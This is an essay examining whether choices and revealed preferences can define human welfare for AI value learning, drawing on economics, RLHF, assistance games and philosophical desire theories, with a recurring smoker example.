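# Whether revealed preferences can define human welfare for AI value learning

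## What it means to define welfare by choices

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value from data and act on it. Much of this data records choices, such as what a shopper bought, which route a driver took, or which of two answers a user picked. Economists use the term revealed preference for a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses rather than says. Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a person's life goes for that person. To define welfare by choices is to hold that one option is better for a person than another exactly when it ranks higher in her revealed preferences. A system with a correct model of those preferences would then also have a correct model of what is good for her.

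Defining welfare by choices takes two steps, from choice to preference and from preference to welfare. Applying that definition to AI adds a third, from welfare to the goal of an AI system. Each step can fail even if the others hold. Kreitner (2021), in *Anti-preferences*, a critique of the way economists and lawyers reason from preferences, calls the first two steps a "double proxy", in which choices stand in for preferences and preferences stand in for welfare.

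False beliefs can break the link between choice and preference. Someone who steps into the road thinking it is clear, and gets run over, did not prefer to be run over. Lack of money can break it too, since a poor family may want a medicine as much as the rich family that buys it but be unable to afford it. The link between preference and welfare fails in different cases. Kreitner contrasts healthcare, where people probably have preferences that track their own good but these are hard to discover through surveys, with the environment, where even a perfect survey would record concerns that reach far beyond anyone's own life. In everyday shopping both links mostly hold, because buyers are reasonably well informed and are buying for themselves.

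Even if an AI system had a perfect measure of one person's welfare, it would not follow that the system should maximise it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that stealing may be in a person's interest without her being entitled to steal, and an AI system acting for her would be no more entitled. A system's actions may also affect many people, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) stresses that someone then has to decide how to combine preferences that conflict.

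### Revealed preference in economics

The idea goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson. Economists had long explained demand by utility, which they first understood as an amount of satisfaction in the buyer's mind. By the 1930s few of them thought they could measure it, but Samuelson (1938) complained in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from what people buy instead.

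Suppose a shopper can buy an apple basket (four apples and two loaves) or a bread basket (two apples and three loaves). On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, so each basket costs $8. She buys the apple basket when she could have bought the bread basket, which reveals a preference for the apple basket. On Thursday loaves have gone up to $3, so the apple basket costs $10 and the bread basket $11. This time she buys the bread basket, though she could have afforded the apple basket.

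Her two purchases break the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under the axiom, as stated in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), a buyer who reveals a preference for one bundle over another must not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. A buyer can change her purchase without breaking the axiom. If apples had risen to $2 and loaves had fallen to $1, the bread basket would have cost $7 and the apple basket $10. Switching to bread would then have been consistent, because the apple basket would have cost more than she spent.

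In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition by ruling out longer loops, such as a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat considered the realistic case of a finite list of purchases. He proved that a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's condition holds exactly when the purchases maximise some utility function. This let economists use utility again, but only as a set of numbers that reproduces the choices.

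According to Econlib's biographical entry *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Kreitner quotes at length, reads revealed preference theory much more narrowly. On his reading, when Pandora chooses option b, we say that she prefers it, but the preference does not explain the choice. Binmore concedes that a theory of this kind is hard to criticise because it has so little content. It also has too little content to support a claim about welfare. If "she prefers b" only means "she chooses b", then saying that b is better for her because she prefers it only means that b is better for her because she chose it, which is the claim that needed an argument.

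Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, which describe a person's choices, from mental preferences, which are the person's actual attitudes to the options. They imagine someone with clear desires who, because of a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that satisfies those desires least. His choices are consistent, so a utility function can represent them, but it ranks the options in the reverse order of his desires. They also describe an employer who seems to prefer candidate A to candidate B but is only taking the top file from an alphabetical pile.

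### From purchases to reward functions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which gives each state or action a number, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse problem of extracting the reward function from behaviour that is already optimal. This is useful for the many tasks where plenty of people can show what they want but nobody can write down the right reward function. Later work built on the same idea, including assistance games, in which a machine acts for a person whose reward function it has to infer.

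Real people do not behave optimally, so researchers usually add noise. The most common model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss under the name Boltzmann rationality, is

P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, and U(c) is the utility of that choice (its expected utility, where the outcome is uncertain). β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes the option with the highest utility approaches 1.

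Training on human feedback, now the standard way of aligning AI systems, uses the two-option case. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. The researchers discard the pairs she cannot compare and fit a reward function that makes her other answers probable. The difference between two clips' rewards predicts which she will prefer, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. For chatbots, people compare written answers instead of clips, and the usual formula, as given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the one above with β fixed at 1.

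In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat demonstrations, comparisons, and even a person's pushing a robot away or switching it off as choices that carry information about a reward function. This broad notion of choice covers quite different things. A shopper lives with what she buys, while a person comparing two chatbot answers may be judging text that somebody else will use. Inferring welfare from preferences looks harder in the second case, since the choice may hardly affect the rater's own life.

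### What the smoker's choices show

Consider a smoker. Over a long stretch of observation, whenever she has a cigarette to hand and is free to light it, she lights up on nine occasions out of ten. Her options are to smoke or to abstain, and for two options the formula gives

P(smoke) / P(abstain) = exp(β [U(smoke) − U(abstain)])

The left-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. With β = 1, taking logarithms gives a utility gap of ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of smoking.

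The gap of 2.2 has no fixed unit, because its scale depends on β, which the observer assumed. The choices fix only the product of β and the gap, so the same behaviour gives a gap of 1.1 at β = 2 and 4.4 at β = ½. The utilities also have no zero point. Adding 100 to both leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so a gap of 2.2 is compatible with both options being good for her or both being dreadful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, likewise advises testing reward models in general on comparisons outside their training data and not reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

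Someone who chooses tea over coffee on nine mornings out of ten also has an estimated gap of 2.2. If the smoker chose to smoke every time, her estimated gap would grow without limit, but that would not mean cigarettes were infinitely good for her.

What the number does support is a forecast. If her circumstances stay the same, she will probably light the next cigarette. About her good it leaves nearly everything open. One woman might smoke at this rate because she has weighed the danger to her lungs and decided that the pleasure is worth it. Another might smoke at the same rate after five years of trying to stop. The formula assigns both of them 2.2, and a household AI system that took the 2.2 as a measure of their good would keep both of them in cigarettes. (Whether richer data on behaviour could tell the two women apart is a further problem.)

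### Evidence of welfare, or welfare itself

The claim that the 2.2 bears on the smoker's good can be constitutive or evidential. The constitutive claim is that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. If that is true, and the number captures her preference correctly, there is nothing more to learn about whether smoking is good for her. The weaker, evidential claim is that a preference is a sign of what is good for a person, as a fever is a sign of infection. The sign can be strong or weak, and other evidence can outweigh it.

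The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Kreitner quotes, defends the evidential claim. He argues that when people are well informed and looking after their own interests, they prefer an option because it is good for them, and their preference does not make it good. Kreitner largely agrees but suspects that Hausman overstates the point, since on some theories satisfying a preference benefits a person partly because the preference is her own.

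The two claims have different implications for how an AI system should handle new information. Suppose the system learns that the smoker has paid for a course to help her quit. Under the evidential claim, it may have reason to revise its estimate of her good even if it still expects her to smoke nine times in ten. Under the constitutive claim, the payment matters only as evidence of another preference, which the system must weigh along with her preference for cigarettes.

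Some recent work on AI alignment treats choices, more or less explicitly, as evidence of welfare rather than as its definition. *Positive Alignment* (2026) objects that training on preferences aims to satisfy those preferences, while users may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to understanding. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a person's true wellbeing the target. It states that no system can observe this wellbeing, and has the system estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language. Choices then only have to be evidence of wellbeing, which is a much weaker requirement than defining it, but the proposal still needs some account of what the system is estimating.

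Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three families. Pleasure theories, such as hedonism, hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasant experiences outweigh its unpleasant ones. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

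The three families can disagree about whether the same event made someone better off. In Kreitner's example, a diner orders chicken, but the waiter brings steak by mistake, and it turns out to be the best meal she has had in years. The mistake made her better off on a pleasure theory but worse off on a strict preference theory. In the smoker's case, a pleasure theorist would weigh the enjoyment of each cigarette against the craving and the later illness. A desire theorist would ask what else she wants. Someone whose list includes health would count the damage to her lungs against smoking even if she does not care about it. Only desire theorists can hold the constitutive claim, but theorists of all three kinds can accept the evidential claim, because a person's choices might be a fair sign of what she enjoys, what she wants, or what is on the list.

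Economists overwhelmingly favour defining welfare by preferences. Kreitner says this is because preferences leave room for each person's own idea of a good life, and because they are easier to identify than pleasure, being closely tied to choice. Both advantages shrink when economists correct preferences for ignorance or bad reasoning. No one has observed the corrected ranking, and Kreitner thinks the correction leans towards an objective list of what is good for people, because it replaces what they want with what they should want.

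Gabriel distinguishes six possible aims for AI alignment. A system could follow a person's instructions, or the intentions behind them. It could do what her behaviour reveals that she prefers, or what she would want if she were rational and informed. It could do what is objectively in her interest. Or it could act on values, doing what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. Satisfying her revealed preferences and promoting her wellbeing are separate aims here, and Gabriel thinks the first may be only "a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy". Defining welfare by choices makes the two aims identical, so a system that lit the smoker's next cigarette would, by definition, be acting in her interest.

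## The case for learning a person's good from their choices

A defender of this view need only hold that nobody else's standard of what is good for a person should replace her own. The defender can still accept that some of her choices are bad for her. The economist John Harsanyi called this principle preference autonomy in a 1977 essay, which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He wrote that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

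Harsanyi argued for the principle partly by rejecting its rivals. He thought hedonism rests on outdated psychology. When he gives a friend a present, he mainly wants to please the friend, and someone working on a problem may care more about solving it than about the pleasure of having solved it. The philosopher G. E. Moore had instead valued "mental states of intrinsic worth", such as those that come with philosophy or friendship. Harsanyi replied that people want other things too, and that Moore had no clear test for which states had intrinsic worth.

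Harsanyi's example of the gift does not refute hedonism, because a hedonist can agree that people want many things besides pleasure and still hold that only pleasure makes their lives go better. His complaint that Moore's test is unclear is harder to answer, because somebody would have to apply that test to other people's lives.

Harsanyi accepted that people can want things that are bad for them, but he thought this could only mean that what they now seek conflicts with their own deeper preferences. So he separated a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. A woman who has weighed the danger of smoking may truly prefer to smoke, while another who smokes just as often but has spent five years trying to stop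 may truly prefer to quit. But nobody can observe a true preference, so whoever estimates it regains some of the authority over another person's good that Harsanyi wanted to deny them.

Harsanyi also thought that people value choosing for themselves. Suppose one option leads to a result worth 100 and another to a result worth 95, and a free choice between them is itself worth 10. Harsanyi counts the 95 option as permissible too, because 95 + 10 is at least 100. He had in mind moral rules so strict that people could hardly justify reading a book for fun, but the same reasoning applies to an AI assistant that picks a person's lunch. If choosing is worth more to her than the difference between the lunches, she is worse off than if she had chosen either one herself, even when the assistant picks the better one. This is a good reason to let people choose, but a hedonist could accept it, so it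 does not show that choices define a person's good.

### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, one of the two computer scientists behind the early work on inverse reinforcement learning, has proposed building AI systems around preferences. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, offers three principles as a guide for researchers:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
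2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preference" to cover everything a person might care about, however far into the future. A person shown two films of future lives she might lead, each detailed enough to amount to a virtual experience, could say which life she prefers or that she is indifferent. Lighting a cigarette is only evidence of which life she would pick, since a smoker might light up nine times in ten and still prefer the life in which she quits.

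Preferences of this kind also extend beyond a person's own welfare, and Russell notes that they include the wellbeing of animals. A mother might prefer a film in which she works nights for twenty years and her daughter becomes a doctor to one in which her own life is easier. A machine that realised her preferences would give her the harder life. Russell calls a machine built on his principles beneficial to humans, but by his own definition it could serve a person's preferences perfectly and leave her worse off. To turn his proposal into an account of welfare, someone would have to pick out the preferences that concern her own life, which can be hard in cases like the mother's.

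People often ask Russell whose values he would put into the machine, and what gives a well-off Western scientist the right to choose them. He replies that he would put in none. The machine would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, using billions of separate models if necessary. The case for this approach is that it respects differences between people and doesn't rely on a committee of experts to agree on what a good life looks like.

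The machine also would not have to copy the behaviour it observes. Russell imagines an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's university education. The machine would learn that he badly wants to educate his children, and would look for ways to help him without harming others. (Russell adds that people who actively want others to suffer may need different treatment, and Harsanyi excludes such preferences from the social total.) The example depends on the machine identifying the right desire behind the bribes, when other desires could have produced the same behaviour.

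Russell is hopeful about this partly because there is so much data. We can learn something about what people wanted from Sumerian records of copper traded for barley, and from films, books and the layout of a living room. An alien who visited Earth while everyone was on holiday could learn from the carpets that people like soft, warm floors, and from the vases in the middle of tables that people do not want vases to fall and break. Some choices also indicate how much a person wants something. In Harsanyi's example, someone risks his life escaping from a despotic government that tried to keep him out of higher education, which is a fairly sure sign that he values a university education very highly. Evidence like the carpets and vases is most useful for learning about wants that nearly everyone shares, and would do little to distinguish between the two smokers.

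Russell has a further reason for tying preferences to behaviour. He thinks it would probably be meaningless to say that a person has a preference if it would make no difference to any choice she might make, actual or hypothetical. Hypothetical choices have to be included because nobody can really offer her the two films. The machine observes only a small sample of the choices that, on Russell's account, give her preferences their meaning.

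### How an assistance game works

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned these ideas into a game, which researchers now call an assistance game. In the paper's example, a robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. The robot is therefore given a fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and has to learn what that reward is.

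At the start, a state of the world and a value of θ are drawn at random. θ is a parameter that determines how much reward the person gets from each outcome. Only the person sees θ, but both she and the robot know how likely each value was beforehand. At every step, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other has done. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on θ, and the world moves to a new state. The robot uses her actions to update its beliefs about θ. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot has a reason to learn, even though no rule requires it.

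In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and that the robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely. On her own, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.

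But suppose the robot assumes that she acts as she would on her own. If she makes two paperclips, the robot concludes that θ is somewhere between ½ and 1, or 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth only 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 on her own move but gains her 3.2 on the robot's.

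An observer who took her move as a plain revealed preference would wrongly conclude that she prefers one paperclip and one staple to two paperclips. She chose partly to inform the robot about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that ignoring the robot is not always the best way to teach it. Better teaching improves the estimate of θ, but it does not show that θ measures her welfare.

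Uncertainty about θ also gives the robot a reason to defer. Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out the smoker's cigarettes. It estimates an 80% chance that this would be worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it would be worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the robot announces its plan and she switches it off exactly when the plan would be bad for her according to θ, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10, or 8. A robot that was certain the plan was worth 10 to her would gain nothing by waiting. Russell's later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* reports the general result that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never loses by letting her switch it off.

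Waiting is worth less if she is bad at using the switch. If she pressed it at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act at once. The basic game avoids this problem by assuming that she knows θ and acts sensibly on it. That assumption suits the woman who has weighed the danger and decided to smoke, but it is much less convincing for the woman who has been trying to stop for five years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists later versions of the game for people who are not fully rational and for people who do not know their own preferences.

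More recent papers relax some of these assumptions and keep others. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still has a person who knows the objective and a robot that does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant cannot alter them.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that a robot unsure which utility function a person has may still assume she has one. A smoker who wants both to light up and to quit may have no single θ for the robot to find. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) begins with a version of the game in which a single numerical scale ranks all the person's options, but argues, as its title indicates, that safe AI also has to allow for incomplete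 preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

### Bernheim and Rangel's choice-based welfare economics

Economists had already worked out how to base welfare judgements on choice without assuming a complete ranking. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) presents a method designed to work even when people choose inconsistently. In their view, choices arguably give good guidance simply because they are choices, and they do not look for a hidden utility function behind them.

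Their rule is that option x beats option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In symbols:

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G such that x and y are both in X

Here X is the set of options and d is the condition under which she chooses, such as the time of day or the order of a list. C(X, d) contains the options she is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the collection of situations that count.

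Suppose a canteen app offers salad, curry and fish pie, and preselects one of them. A diner keeps the preselected dish if it is the salad or the curry, but switches to the salad if it is the pie. She follows the same pattern when only two dishes are on the menu, so she never orders the pie. Salad and curry therefore both beat the pie, but neither beats the other, because she sometimes orders the curry when she could have had the salad, and sometimes the reverse.

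An assistant that followed the rule would keep the pie off her tray and take no side between salad and curry. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so a series of improvements cannot lead back to where it began. They also prove that when a choice counts, P* never ranks another available option above the chosen one. Of all the rankings with this second property, P* ranks the most pairs. These results make P* attractive to someone who distrusts experts.

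The drawback of P* is that a single exception can remove a ranking. If the smoker refuses even once, P* leaves smoking and abstaining unranked, however often the smoker lights up. Adding more situations to G can only remove rankings. Bernheim and Rangel admit that if G took in every conceivable situation, choice might become "essentially useless" as a guide. Russell's abundance of data is therefore both a help and a problem, and a lot depends on which choices count.

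Bernheim and Rangel would exclude situations in which the person was mistaken about her options. Suppose that whenever the app preselected the curry, it showed the salad in grey, and she thought the salad had sold out, so she was choosing only between curry and pie. In the orders that remain after excluding these, she chooses salad over curry. The exclusion rests on a fact about what she believed, so nobody had to decide that salad is better for her.

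Cases of self-control are harder. Suppose instead that she picks the salad when she orders a day ahead and the curry when she orders at the counter. Someone might trust the early order because she made it away from temptation, or the later one because only a person standing in front of the curry fully appreciates it. Bernheim and Rangel say that the pattern of choices cannot settle which order to trust. Asking her which should count would not settle it either, because she would have to answer in advance, and advance choices are what is in dispute. Bernheim and Rangel are content to leave salad and curry unranked. Anyone who throws out one of the orders is relying on a view about when she is the better judge of her own good, and that does bring in a judgement about welfare.

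Addiction falls somewhere between the two. Bernheim and Rangel summarise earlier work in which they cite evidence that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards when the user meets cues linked to the substance. They would set aside choices made near those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. For the smoker, that could mean ignoring the cigarettes she lights in company and counting the course she paid for. An evaluator has to say what the reward is before calling a forecast of it wrong, so the exclusion is less purely factual than it looks. If the reward is enjoyment, the evaluator has assumed part of a pleasure theory.

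Even earlier, an evaluator has to make a smaller judgement about which features belong to an option and which are only conditions of choosing it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if someone else made the choice for her. A red car stays red whoever picks it, whereas choosing on Monday rather than Tuesday is a fact about the chooser. They accept that other analysts may classify features differently. Leaving a preselected button out of the description of a curry is still a decision about what matters, even though hardly anyone would insist that the button makes the curry better for her.

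Bernheim has written that the framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice rather than wellbeing or underlying objectives. On this definition, "welfare" is a technical term for the standard a planner should follow when acting on someone's behalf. A reader can accept the rule as a fair way to treat people and still doubt that P* measures how well their lives are going.

### Hausman's fallback

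Preferences can be evidence of a person's welfare even if choices do not define it. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch sets out the three conditions under which Daniel Hausman thinks this works: people must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and be aiming at their own good. On this account, economists can learn about welfare from choices without settling which theory of welfare is correct.

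The conditions exclude many awkward cases. Someone who drinks water without knowing it contains arsenic has a false belief. A mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger is not aiming at her own good, and neither is the mother who works nights for her daughter. Hersch also mentions a smoker who knows she could quit and correctly judges that smoking is bad for her, but carries on through weakness of will, so she meets the first two conditions but fails the third.

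The evidence is also richer than behaviour alone. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". He understands a preference as a person's comparative judgement of her options, taking everything into account. A system that used this definition would have to infer that judgement from what she does, then assess whether it is a good sign of her welfare.

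To tell when people are competent judges, an economist needs some idea of what is good for them. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, for example that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. But if platitudes already tell an economist what is good for people, why look at their choices? On Hersch's charitable reading, platitudes identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and an economist can then trust their choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. Choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms might be such a situation.

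Hersch's main objection is that platitudes can give just as much reason to trust other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction or figures on life expectancy. When these disagree with people's choices, a policymaker cannot use Hausman's account to decide which to follow. An AI system with access to the smoker's purchases, her answers to a wellbeing survey and her lung tests would face the same problem. To weight the three measures and combine them, it would need information about how closely each one tracks her welfare.

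Hausman's account is easier to defend than Harsanyi's principle, but it offers less protection against people who claim to know better. If preferences are only evidence, a doctor or an AI system with better evidence could be right about the smoker's good even when her informed and careful preferences conflict with that judgment, a possibility Harsanyi's principle rules out.

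## Welfare as fit with a person's whole pattern of desires

Hausman keeps preferences as evidence of welfare but gives up the claim that they define it. A defender who wants to keep that claim can change which preferences count. A single choice shows, at most, which desire was strongest on that occasion. When the smoker lights up, she still has the desires she didn't act on, and she will still have most of them an hour later, when the craving has passed. On the overall-desire view, something is good for a person to the extent that it fits her desires taken together. A choice can therefore be bad for her by her own standards, without appeal to an outside standard such as a doctor's.

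Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know he has become severely allergic to cherries. Heathwood accepts that getting the pie is good for the man in itself. But eating it is bad for him overall, because it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as his desires to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike, and these outweigh his desire for the pie. This conclusion relies only on desires he has or will have, not on a guess that he would stop wanting the pie if he knew about the allergy.

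The simplest version of the view adds up the desires that an option satisfies and subtracts those it frustrates:

F(x) = Σ wᵢ sᵢ(x)

Here wᵢ is the strength of desire i, and sᵢ(x) is +1 if option x satisfies that desire and −1 if x frustrates it. Suppose the smoker has a craving of weight 3, a wish of weight 2 to stay healthy, and a wish of weight 2 to set her child an example. Then

F(smoke) = 3 − 2 − 2 = −1

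F(abstain) = −3 + 2 + 2 = +1

Abstaining fits her desires better, though she usually smokes. If a desire's weight were simply its influence on her behaviour, the two wishes would together outweigh the craving and she would usually abstain. So anyone who accepts these weights has to measure them by something other than what she does when cigarettes are available.

Economists often measure the strength of a desire by choices between gambles. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, describes Angela, who likes orange juice best, then apple juice, then water. The gap between the two juices is twice the gap between apple juice and water, so she would be indifferent between a certain apple juice and a one-in-three chance of orange juice with water otherwise. Barrett thinks strength of desire is a basic psychological fact that doesn't need to be translated into gambles. Choices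 between gambles at least give a learner something to observe, but a smoker might choose differently with a packet of cigarettes in front of her than after breakfast.

An observer also has to decide which desires to count. If the smoker wants healthy lungs only so that she can keep up with her child on a bicycle, counting both desires would be double counting. Desire theorists usually count only what a person wants for its own sake. In one of Heathwood's examples, a woman wants snow in the mountains for a skiing trip but has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls. But he also describes a father who wants to see A's on his son's report card. The father may want the grades only as a means to something else, yet getting them seems good for him. A learner would need to know why people want things, and that is harder to find out than what they want.

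### Why adding up is not enough

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes theories on which what is best for someone is whatever would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. A summative theory determines this by adding up all his satisfied and frustrated desires. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes Parfit's objection to the summative theory. Parfit imagines offering to improve the life of someone who believes the theory by injecting him with an addictive drug. The man will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which Parfit will always supply immediately. The injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and the desire would hurt only if he had to wait more than an hour.

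If each morning's desire for an injection has a weight of 3, satisfying it daily for forty years adds 3 × 365 × 40, or 43,800, to the man's total. But Parfit finds it implausible that making him an addict benefits him.

The smoker's −1 has a similar problem, because it covers a single cigarette. Suppose she has twenty cravings a day. If each craving counts separately while her two wishes count once, a day of smoking scores 20 × 3 − 4, or +56. If the wishes count again with every cigarette, it scores −20. Heathwood notes that desire theorists disagree about whether how long a desire lasts affects the value of satisfying it. For the smoker, the answer could determine whether her habit is good for her.

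If welfare is the total of a person's satisfied desires, each weighted by what she would pay to satisfy it, she can raise her welfare by thinking of something new to want. In a case that Heathwood takes from the philosopher Fred Feldman, Lois is showing some children round a museum when she hears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She now wants not to be eaten by one, and that desire is satisfied. It has a large weight, because she would pay more to satisfy it than almost any other desire she has that day, but her day is no better than if she had not heard the remark.

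Parfit proposed counting global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The man can prefer a life without the drug even if it contains fewer satisfied desires. Choosing between Russell's two films of future lives also expresses a global preference, and the smoker might well pick the film in which she quits.

A global theory, which ranks whole lives, gets a different case wrong. Heathwood imagines a runaway trolley about to kill five workers. A woman can save them by diverting it onto the side track where she is standing. She reflects that each of the five matters as much as she does, and pulls the lever. She preferred the life in which she saves them and dies, so a global theory seems to imply that this life was better for her than the longer one. A summative theory avoids this result because she would have satisfied many more desires had she lived,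 but it gets the addict case wrong.

In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) raises two more problems for ranking whole lives. Both concern the version in Rawls's account of the good, which looks for the life a person would rationally prefer. She might rank lives differently at 18, 50 and 85, and it is unclear which ranking should count. Judging her actual life by how closely it resembles her favourite would also be a mistake, since her second-best life might look nothing like the best.

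Both problems would affect a machine that learns from behaviour. It could ask her to compare whole lives, or learn from rare, large decisions such as emigrating or having a child, but it would still have to choose which year's answer to rely on.

### Informed desires and ideal advisers

A more common refinement replaces a person's desires with informed ones, like Harsanyi's true preferences, before anyone adds or ranks them. The philosopher Richard Brandt defended a theory of this kind in 1979. On a standard formulation, which Heathwood traces to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a person's good is what she would want if she knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. The facts have to be non-evaluative because if they included what was good for her, the theory would assume what it is meant to explain.

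The smoker probably already knows the statistics on lung disease. Vivid appreciation would mean grasping what the last two years of such a disease are like, hour by hour. That might weaken her craving, or it might leave the craving unchanged and add dread. A learner could observe how she behaves after a frightening scan, but the scan would give her only a few of the facts. To go further, the learner would need a psychological theory of how her desires respond to information she has never had, and it could not use her actual choices to check that theory.

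Even a perfect forecast might identify the wrong things. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, points out that a fully informed version of himself might love caviar, but giving caviar to the actual Griffin, who has not acquired the taste, would not benefit him. This is awkward for desire theorists, since one attraction of their view was that a person's good could not consist of things she doesn't care about.

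In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed an ideal adviser account, which asks what an informed version of a person would want her actual, uninformed self to want or seek, rather than what the informed version would want for herself. Griffin's adviser can therefore love caviar and still recommend toast to him. But the adviser might also despise him. Heathwood imagines the adviser thinking that anyone so ignorant deserves to get the caviar anyway. If the theorist stipulates that the adviser cares only about Griffin's wellbeing, the account seems circular, because it defines what is good for Griffin as what someone who wants what is good for him would want for him.

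*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) quotes two philosophers, David Sobel and Connie Rosati, who dispute the adviser's ability to judge welfare. Sobel accepts that the adviser version avoids the caviar mistake, but he thinks it is misguided to hope to assess welfare from a fully informed standpoint. The smoker's case suggests why, since her adviser would have to appreciate vividly both thirty years of addiction and a life in which she never wanted a cigarette. It is hard to see how one person could do both, because someone who remembers the craving no longer knows what it is like never to have felt it.

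Rosati objects that a person might not recognise her fully informed counterpart as an authority. Suppose a smoker's counterpart has vividly taken in every possible death from lung disease and now cares about little else. The smoker could reasonably ask why her counterpart's wishes should settle what is good for her. A value learner would face a further difficulty because it could only simulate the counterpart. If two simulations gave opposite advice, the smoker's current behaviour would not show which was right.

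### Being disposed to act and being attracted

Heathwood asks which kind of desire matters for welfare, without requiring that desires be informed. To want something in the behavioural sense is to be disposed to try to get it. To want it in the genuine-attraction sense is to find it appealing and view it with some enthusiasm. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who has been working indoors all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who needs company, and Gosling goes to him with a sinking heart. Because Gosling freely chose to go, going was what he most wanted in the behavioural sense, but he did not want to go at all in the genuine-attraction sense.

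Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction bears on welfare. The distinction also affects whether desires can be weighted and added. In the behavioural sense, a person's strongest desire is for the option she would choose, her next strongest is for what she would choose if the first were unavailable, and so on. This ranks her desires but gives no weights to add, unless her choices between gambles supply them. Attraction comes in degrees, as the weights wᵢ require, but choices are a much poorer guide to it.

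If the man in Parfit's story takes the drug without enthusiasm, satisfying his desire does him no good on Heathwood's view, and his 43,800 disappears. If the drug genuinely appeals to him, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him, even if he wishes he didn't have it. Heathwood compares this to introducing someone to a harmless new hobby. His view is easier to accept because Parfit's story leaves out the illness, the expense and the worry about supply. But a man who loves his morning injection and still wishes he were free of it has a complaint that the hobbyist does not. Heathwood's theory gives that complaint no weight unless freedom from the drug also genuinely appeals to him.

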